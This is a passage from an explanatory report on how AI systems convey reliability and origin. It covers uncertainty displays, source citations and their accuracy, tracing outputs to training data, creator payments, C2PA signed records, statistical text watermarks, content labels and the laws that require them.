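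Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, where a user is least able to notice a mistake.

A display can also mark which details are uncertain. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. In the first experiment, 90 participants used either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool was faster, but for one car it tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and many people relied on the wrong figure.

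In a second experiment, the researchers used colour-coded highlighting to mark potentially wrong information for some users. These users spotted errors substantially more often and made more accurate decisions overall. Users can look up a highlighted figure much more quickly than they can check the whole answer. In a drafted reply, the software could highlight "800 mg" but not the greeting. However, a doctor might assume that everything without a highlight is correct, as some skilled readers of mammograms may have done with unmarked areas.

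### Explanations in a design tool

App design has no single right answer, so explanations may serve a purpose other than helping designers verify one. In *Supporting Novice Creativity in Design Education Through Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Al-sa'di and Miller, 2026), 75 novice designers created mobile app screens online. They worked without AI, with AI designs far better than their own, and with AI designs that came with explanations.

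Seeing superior AI designs without explanations lowered participants' confidence in their own creativity by about one point on a seven-point scale. Seeing them with explanations raised it by about 0.4 points. Experts who didn't know which condition each design came from rated its creativity on a nine-point scale. Designs made without AI averaged 6.2, those made after seeing unexplained AI designs averaged 5.3, and those made after seeing explained ones averaged 6.7.

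The explained version also let users adjust the AI's designs and gave them feedback based on design principles, so any of these features could have caused the improvement. The platform's landing page displayed the title "Preserving Novice Creativity under AI Overperformance", which hinted at the result the researchers expected. The paper reports a 1.18-point fall in confidence, but its before-and-after averages differ by 1.08. The study also did not test whether the novices could tell a good AI design from a bad one, so it provides little evidence about appropriate reliance.

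### Why some displays help

The doctor's calculation, pL > c, is one way to explain these results. A highlighted path or a link to a source lowers c, the time and effort checking takes. A warning such as "I'm not sure" raises the user's estimate of p, the chance that the answer is wrong, which may be why even random warnings made people more careful. The 50-cent bonus raised L, the user's loss from a mistake. Marking a doubtful figure both warns the user and shows where to look.

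A fluent reason that the user can't verify makes her less likely to check the answer, because it lowers her estimate of p without making checking any easier. This would explain why the same kind of text increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. In the doctor's inbox, a list of the patient's drugs would therefore probably help more than a paragraph on why ibuprofen is suitable, even if doctors preferred the paragraph.

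All of these experiments used volunteers or paid online workers, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Most participants had to choose from a few options, one of which was right, whereas a doctor has to judge several claims in one message. The setting can also matter a lot. Kim and colleagues found that 16 people who talked through their thinking with a researcher present opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment with Theta. A doctor has more knowledge and more at stake than an online worker, but also has little time because other patients are waiting.

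A hospital could test displays on its own staff by randomly varying which display appears with each draft and planting errors in some of the drafts. It would need to count the wrong drafts doctors tried to send and the good ones they discarded, and measure the time they spent on both kinds of draft.

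## Citations that tie generated claims to sources

Suppose the drafted reply about the swollen knee warns against combining ibuprofen with warfarin and links to a drug guideline. The doctor can then open the guideline and look for the warning, which is quicker than searching for it herself. But people use the word "attribution" for three different things, and a link like this does only one of them:

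- citing a source where the reader can check a claim
- tracing an output to the training data that gave rise to it
- crediting the people whose work the system used, by name or with money.

The guideline may confirm the warning even though the model learned it from other texts, whose authors get no credit.

### Searching before or after writing

Systems that cite sources commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and a model writes from them:

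1. The software splits its documents into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
3. It numbers the best passages and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer and puts a passage's number after each claim that the passage should support.
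5. The interface turns the numbers into links.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* warns that answers produced this way can still contain hallucinations. The search may miss the right passage, and the model may misread a passage or add something from memory.

Software can also add citations after the model has written the whole answer, by searching for pages that agree with each sentence. This works with any model, but because the search comes second, the links can't show where the answer came from. The doctor sees the same kind of link in both cases.

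*Trust, truth and transparency* reports a test of nine chatbots on surgical information. Four gave no references by default, but all nine did when asked.

### Measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". A statement qualifies if a typical reader who knows its context would agree with the sentence "According to these sources, [statement]". The context matters because a reader can test "it is unsafe with warfarin" only if they know that "it" means ibuprofen. The test measures whether the sources support a statement, not whether the statement is true, so a sentence that accurately repeats an outdated guideline passes.

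Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define two measures:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic". Suppose a reply about the knee has five sentences and six citations:

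| Sentence | Citations that support it | Citations that don't | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen reduces swelling | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Take it with food | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Do not combine it with warfarin | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Most swollen knees recover within a week | 0 | 1 | No |
| See a doctor if the knee is hot and you have a fever | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Recall is 4/5 (80%) and precision is 4/6 (about 67%). A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together fully support it and no single citation does.

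Either measure is easy to game on its own. A system that cited hundreds of pages after every sentence could have high recall but very low precision, while one that gave a single accurate citation for the whole reply would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Neither measure weighs claims by importance, so an unsupported dose counts the same as an unsupported remark about how common knee injuries are.

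### Correct citations that don't show where a claim came from

A source can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. For example, a model may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a retrieved page because it contains the same fact. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the researchers call this post-rationalisation.

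Like other unfaithful explanations, a citation to a source the model didn't rely on matters more for predicting later drafts than for checking a single one. If the clinic lowers the maximum dose in its guideline, a model that relies on the document will change its drafts, but one that relies on memory may keep recommending the old dose while linking to the new guideline. The clinic could test for this by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline and generating the draft again.

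Wallat and colleagues ran a different test on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to write from retrieved documents. The model answered questions using five short Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

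The researchers planted the phrases, so the 57% can't be taken as the rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use. A relevant page that contains the right words can also look like a reasonable source. The extra text may have changed how the model reached its answer, and the researchers tested only one model. But the results suggest that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, even when those words state no fact.

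### Whether the links work

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation in health information: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Software can answer the first question fairly well.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

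Two of the systems were research agents, which search many times and write a long report with citations. They invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Most of the difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. In a separate test with questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

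Dead links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, so the models could replace dead ones before finishing an answer. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visitors or charged for access.

### Whether the sources support the claims

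A working link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check answers to 1,450 queries from four generative search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the generated sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Precision was lower where people found the answers more helpful (a correlation of −0.96). The researchers suspect that copying from a cited page makes a citation accurate but often adds text that doesn't answer the question.

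A later audit of medical answers found similar problems. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Their system, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to split each answer into medical facts and check whether the cited pages support them. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments supported the results.

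In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a sourcing problem in 31%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted these figures. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The EBU also reported some improvement since an earlier BBC test. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but do not appear to have published a repeat in 2026.

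Research agents can produce far more citations than anyone is likely to check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions. The table shows four of the models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
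| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic therefore has only weak evidence for the claim. When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when combining many pages.

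The scoring may have been too strict, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. A language model also judged whether the pages supported the claims, and such judges make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models in this role. Their F1 scores for judging support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), and the differences between them could have been due to chance. The test was deliberately hard, and only 18.4% of its claims were supported.

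In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to judge whether sources supported statements. They put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents in August 2025. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for GPT-5's research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The exact figures are uncertain because the model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's, but its mistakes probably don't fully explain a gap this wide.

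The same audit shows why it isn't enough for sources to support the claims that cite them. On debate questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, 55% to 95% of the research agents' answers gave arguments for only one side. Even if every citation in such an answer were accurate, a reader who opened them all might not learn the other side's arguments. Similarly, a study of healthy adults could support a drafted sentence about ibuprofen but be a poor basis for advising a patient with kidney disease.

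### Where citations get lost

Research systems often divide work between several agents, so a claim can lose its source before the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's output with its own input in three open-source systems. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sampled output. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

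In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the mistakes arose in the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of these were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of a claim or using a claim it had received without one. The researchers then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and gave it original passages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse.

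A tool that drafts replies to patients could avoid some of these problems by linking each sentence directly to a chart entry. The link is less likely to get lost when fewer summaries come between the entry and the draft.

### Whether readers open the links

Even irrelevant citations can make people trust an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either top search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions.

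People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations did not clearly raise it more than one did. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Hovering over a citation to see the web address counted as checking, so participants may have read the cited pages even less often.

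People who checked an answer's citations trusted it less. They may have checked because they were already sceptical, or they may have become sceptical after seeing an irrelevant address. Random citations, once checked, gave no significant advantage over no citations. However, participants had little reason to be careful because nothing depended on the answers. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, participants opened sources 26% of the time.

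Surveys give higher figures among people who use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of them said they always or often click through to the original articles, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports 4% from the same survey, but as a share of all respondents. The two figures are consistent, because only about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

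People may overstate how often they check AI answers. Many respondents in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) said they verify them, especially on health or politics. Yet even scientists sometimes cite papers that don't exist, which they can't have read. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that a review in *The Lancet* found 4,046 probably fake references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers. That is only about one in 24,000, but the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, though it doesn't prove that chatbots generated the references.

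### Tracing an output to training data

A citation leads to a page that may support a claim, but it doesn't show what the model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data for passages that also appear in a model's output. This requires access to the training data. Ai2 has published the data for its OLMo models, but most commercial developers keep theirs private.

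OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. It searches the data using a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow each position. Because the list is sorted, software can halve the remaining entries at each step, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps.

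An exact match proves that the training data contained those words, but not that the model got them from a particular document, because a common warning about warfarin may appear on thousands of pages. The lack of a match doesn't prove that the model came up with the idea independently, either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing a medical leaflet would interrupt matches in the same way.

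Influence methods instead try to estimate cause and effect, meaning how much the probability of an output would fall if a document had not been in the training data. This is similar to how highlighting methods remove one sentence of the input. Measuring influence directly would require retraining the model without the document, which would take far too much computation to do for billions of documents. Influence methods therefore approximate the result, for example from how each document would change the model's weights during training. A high estimate is evidence that a document mattered, but only retraining can confirm it. Even retraining may not settle the question, because training involves chance and one document's effect may be smaller than the difference between two runs on the same data.

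A document can also matter without having any influence by this definition. Suppose two leaflets contain the same warning, and a model learns the warning if it reads at least one of them. Removing either leaflet alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though the model would not learn the warning if both were removed.

### Paying and crediting creators

A payment scheme based on this kind of influence would give neither leaflet's author anything. A fairer rule, the Shapley value, averages each leaflet's effect over every order in which the model could receive them. The model learns the warning from whichever leaflet comes first, so each author gets half the credit. But like SHAP in its full form, the Shapley value requires testing every combination, which is impossible for a large training set.

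Some payments by AI companies do not depend on how much a work influenced a model's output. In 2023, Adobe paid a bonus to photographers and artists whose stock images had helped train its image generator. The bonus depended on how many images they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

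Measuring each source's contribution is more realistic when a system retrieves documents for each answer. Five passages can be included or left out in only 32 combinations, so a developer could generate an answer from each combination and compare the results. The start-up ProRata promised publishers half the revenue from its AI search engine, divided according to its estimate of how much each source contributed to an answer.

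Paying per citation would be simpler, but the money could go to the wrong people. Under post-rationalisation, a page would earn money for matching what the model had already learned. Other pages might influence an answer and earn nothing. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes research that found systems can fetch many pages but cite few. It also describes a study of more than 65,000 responses in which a few outlets received a large share of the news citations. Paying per citation could therefore concentrate money on those outlets, even if they had built on a smaller newspaper's reporting.

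Current measures of contribution are too weak to determine what each author deserves for work used to train a model. For retrieved documents, they could help divide a payment, provided that someone outside the company can check the calculation. But they wouldn't measure what a contribution is worth, because a reporter may spend months establishing a fact that fills six words of the answer. Crediting the reporter by name is easier, since the interface can show who wrote an article the system used without calculating a share.

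## Records and marks that show how content was made

Suppose the doctor attaches an AI-generated drawing of a knee exercise to her reply. To see where the drawing came from, the patient needs its provenance, the record of who or what made it and how it changed afterwards. A link to an article could support the exercise, but it wouldn't show the drawing's origin. Developers can attach a signed record to the file or add a watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself that software can later detect.

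### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed records. These records are publicly called Content Credentials, and engineers call a single record a manifest. A manifest contains assertions (statements about the file), a claim that ties the assertions together, and a digital signature. C2PA (2025) requires every manifest to include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding" that links the manifest to one file.

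For the drawing of the knee exercise, the process could look like this:

1. The image tool generates the drawing and writes its assertions, including one that a generative model created the picture.
2. The tool calculates a hash of the drawing. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code.
3. The tool also hashes the assertions, collects the hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with a private key that only the tool or its maker holds.
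4. The tool stores the manifest inside the image file.
5. The patient's software calculates the hashes again and compares them with those in the manifest. It then uses a matching public key to check the signature.

If anyone has altered the drawing or the assertions since the tool signed them, the codes no longer match.

A forger could still write a new manifest and sign it with their own key. C2PA therefore relies on certificates, which link a key to its owner, and keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue them. Web browsers check secure websites in a similar way. Certificates expire, so the tool can also get a time stamp from a trusted service to prove that the file and its manifest existed while the certificate was valid.

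If the doctor crops the drawing in a program that supports the standard, the old hash no longer matches the file. The program then writes and signs a new manifest that includes the old one as an "ingredient". An ingredient can be an earlier version of the file, a part of it such as one picture in a collage, or an input such as the prompt. After several edits, the manifests form a branching history of the file.

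The patient's software can fully check only the latest version, because the file usually doesn't contain the original drawing to compare with the old hash. The editing program checks the original when it adds it as an ingredient and records the result, and the patient has to trust that record.

The tree can also have gaps. If the doctor crops the drawing in a program that doesn't support the standard, the check fails. If she then opens and re-signs the cropped version in a program that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop too.

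### What a valid signature proves

| What the patient's software finds | What she can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid record from a trusted signer | The file hasn't changed since that signer signed it | Whether the drawing is correct |
| A valid record from an unknown signer | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it | Whether to believe the record |
| A record that doesn't match the file | Something changed after signing | What changed, and whether it matters |
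| No record | Nothing | Whether a person or a model made the drawing |

C2PA stresses that Content Credentials don't establish whether content is true. A camera could sign an unaltered photograph of a staged accident, and an image tool could accurately record that it generated the drawing of the knee bending the wrong way. Learning that a model made the drawing might make the patient more careful, but she would still need someone who knows the exercise to spot the mistake.

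The signer is also usually a product, not a person. To protect privacy, the core standard doesn't cover the identity of the people involved, although extensions can add it. The record on the drawing would therefore lead to the company that makes the image tool, not to the doctor who decided the drawing suited her patient.

Signed records can get lost when people share or convert files. C2PA's remedy is a watermark or digital fingerprint that software can use to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company has attached signed records to images since 2024, and in May 2026 it also began adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. It extended the watermark to audio in July. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds neither signal, because an image without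 them could come from a person, another company's model, or OpenAI's own tools if the signals have been lost.

### Counting favoured words

People copy and paste text, so a message often has no file that could carry a signed record. A European Commission (2026) study divides the techniques for text into watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging, and software that recognises AI-generated writing.

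With logging, the provider keeps everything its model writes and compares a disputed text with this archive. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) object in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that this requires storing every user's conversations. They add that software trained to recognise AI writing is inconsistent and may raise more false alarms for some groups, such as non-native speakers. The privacy objection is weaker in the doctor's case, because the hospital keeps patients' messages anyway. If the hospital stored each draft with the message she sent, it could see exactly which sentences she changed.

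A watermark works without an archive. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple method:

1. Before the model picks a token, software uses the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a favoured share, g, and the rest. The same previous token always leads to the same division.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, and the model picks one token as usual.
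4. To test a text later, a detector recreates the division at each position and counts how many tokens were favoured. It doesn't need access to the model.

Someone who writes without knowing the divisions will use favoured tokens at a rate of about g. If k of a text's T tokens are favoured, the test is

z = (k − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens. The bottom is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance. The table compares two replies with g = 0.5.

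| | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (T) | 200 | 25 |
| Favoured tokens (k) | 130 | 16 |
| Favoured tokens expected by chance | 100 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.07 | 2.5 |
| z | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Chance of so many favoured tokens without a watermark | Less than 1 in 50,000 | About 1 in 9 |

The two replies have almost the same share of favoured tokens, 65% and 64%, but only the long one provides good evidence of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which produces about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. At a share of 65%, z equals 0.3√T, where T is the number of tokens, so a text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold. A 25-token message would need 23 favoured tokens to reach it.

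A stronger nudge towards the favoured tokens lets the detector recognise shorter texts. With one such setting, 200-token texts contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the detector recognised 98.4% of the texts. But a stronger nudge also makes the model use less fitting words more often.

Predictable text is hard to watermark, however long it is. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", and pushing the model towards another name would ruin the sentence. When a model drafts a doctor's reply to a patient, it has more choice of words in "I'm sorry to hear about your knee" than in "400 mg". Most of the watermark may therefore be in the pleasantries, with hardly any in the dose.

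### Marking text without changing the odds

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, replaces the nudge with a tournament. With three rounds, for example, the software draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The final winner becomes the next token. The researchers mostly used 30 rounds.

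A single round with two candidates shows why this needn't change how often the model uses each word. Suppose the model gives "ease" a probability of 0.6 and "reduce" a probability of 0.4. The two draws are both "ease" in 36% of cases and both "reduce" in 16%. In the other 48%, the words differ, and each is equally likely to win when averaged over all possible keys. The probability of "ease" is therefore

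0.36 + 0.48 / 2 = 0.60

This is the same as without a watermark. The winner's score, however, is higher than chance. When the two words differ, at least one has a score of 1 in three quarters of cases. When they are the same, the score is 1 only half the time. The average is

0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.62

Unmarked text would average 0.5, and a detector with the key looks for this difference over many words. If "ease" had a probability of 0.99, the average would be only about 0.505, so predictable text is a problem for this method too.

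Google tested the watermark on users of its chatbot Gemini. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one, then analysed the ratings on about 20 million responses. The rate of "thumbs up" differed by 0.01% and the rate of "thumbs down" by 0.02%. Both differences were well within what chance would produce. Ratings can't reveal mistakes users didn't notice, but a smaller test, in which people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side, also found no significant difference in correctness. The watermark slowed text generation by less than 1%.

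Google introduced SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-generated text, in Gemini. It can identify only text from systems that use it, so companies have to cooperate. Nobody can easily force people who run open models on their own computers to add a watermark.

### What a detector can establish

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 use a version of SynthID-Text to watermark their text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and the company has been adding it to older models. OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) in October. It describes text watermarks as an early technology with significant limitations.

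OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages with a target of 1% false alarms, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). How often its flags are right depends on how common watermarked text is. If a university checks 1,000 answers of this length and 100 carry the watermark, the detector finds 80 and wrongly flags about nine others, so around 90% of its flags are right. If only ten carry the watermark, it finds eight and wrongly flags about ten, so most of its flags are wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more watermarked answers.

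Even a correct flag doesn't show who decided what the text says. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If the doctor writes a reply in English and has Claude translate it into Spanish, the Spanish text carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, although all the medical advice is hers. If a colleague puts the advice from a model's draft entirely into his own words, his message has no watermark, although the model chose the drug. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* similarly says that neither the presence nor the absence of a watermark settles whether students did the work.

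*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) criticises the watermark for flagging text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic replies that light corrections often contain too few word choices for detection. Both can be right, since the result depends on the text's length and how much Claude changed.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company marks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in a model that Anthropic lists as watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern in that model but not in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, an unmarked model from another developer produced a pattern just as large. The watermarked Claude model also refused 44% of the requests, so unevenly that the audit was inconclusive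 under rules set in advance.

One of the two other models later showed a similar pattern, after Anthropic added it to the list of watermarked models. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but a detector with the key would settle the question much faster. Anthropic promised one in August, but it wasn't available for the audit, and OpenAI is giving researchers access first. Most people who suspect that a text is AI-generated therefore still can't check it for these watermarks.

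### Whether platforms show what they know

A signed record helps readers only if the platform they use keeps and displays it. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real footage, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

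A single video can't show how often platforms fail to label AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit the same year with 516 AI-generated posts on several major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Both audits are more than a year old. The result also depends on which generators the testers used, because some attach better records than others.

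The music service Deezer uses its own software to detect tracks that are entirely AI-generated, rather than relying on uploaders to declare them. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, though they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, so the labels inform listeners and also help Deezer decide whom to pay. Deezer is in an easier position than a social network because it hosts one kind of content and has a financial reason to find fakes.

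People who publish AI-generated content also disclose it inconsistently. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 220 election videos made at least partly with AI. *Fortune* reported that more than 70% of them didn't disclose it. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, which deceives voters much less than an invented speech. The count leaves out videos in which the researchers didn't recognise the use of AI.

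### What labels do to readers

Readers could take a label as neutral information about an item's origin, or as a warning not to believe it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024) by varying the labels on news headlines shown to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

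A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally doesn't help readers tell them apart. Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and a label lowers both figures by five points. They now accept fewer false headlines but also reject more true ones, and the gap remains 30 points. Altay and Gilardi traced the drop in belief to readers' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. With a more specific label, such as "translated by AI and checked by an editor", readers might therefore doubt fewer accurate headlines.

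Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues separate two purposes of labelling in *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2024). A label can describe the process by showing that AI was used, or it can warn people that the content could mislead them. A platform can often apply process labels automatically by reading a signed record, but warnings require someone to check the facts. A real photograph with a false caption needs a warning even though no AI was involved. A platform that uses only process labels would leave that photograph unlabelled but label an accurate AI-generated drawing of a knee exercise.

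Labels may also do little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, others saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the messages were or how accurate participants judged them to be.

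The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Readers have little besides the source to judge a headline by, whereas a message that argues for a policy contains reasons they can weigh. The label in the second experiment also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the distrust. A label might matter most to the doctor's patient when the message gives no reasons.

A platform that labels only 30% of generated posts may also make the other 70% look more authentic. In earlier research on fact-checking, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when warnings appeared on only some false headlines, people considered the other false headlines more accurate. They call this the implied truth effect, and the risk for platforms depends on whether it also holds for AI labels.

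### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly chosen process labels. The three sets of rules below differ in whether they cover text and whether the mark must be visible to readers.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Article 50 of the AI Act | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | AI Transparency Act |
| In force since | 2 August 2026, with a transition for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
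| Duty on AI companies | Machine-readable marks | Visible labels and marks in the file's metadata | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty on others | Publishers must disclose deepfakes and some texts | Platforms must check for marks and label posts | Large platforms must show provenance data from 2027 |

In the EU, Article 50 requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output so that software can detect it. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that the rules also exempt very short text. That exemption would be hard to avoid, because statistical watermarks are difficult to detect without enough text.

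The organisation that uses the system has to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* stresses that this review has to be genuine and documented. The exemption is sensible if the reviewer catches mistakes, but if an editor approves articles as inattentively as some programmers approve commands, readers lose the label and gain little in return.

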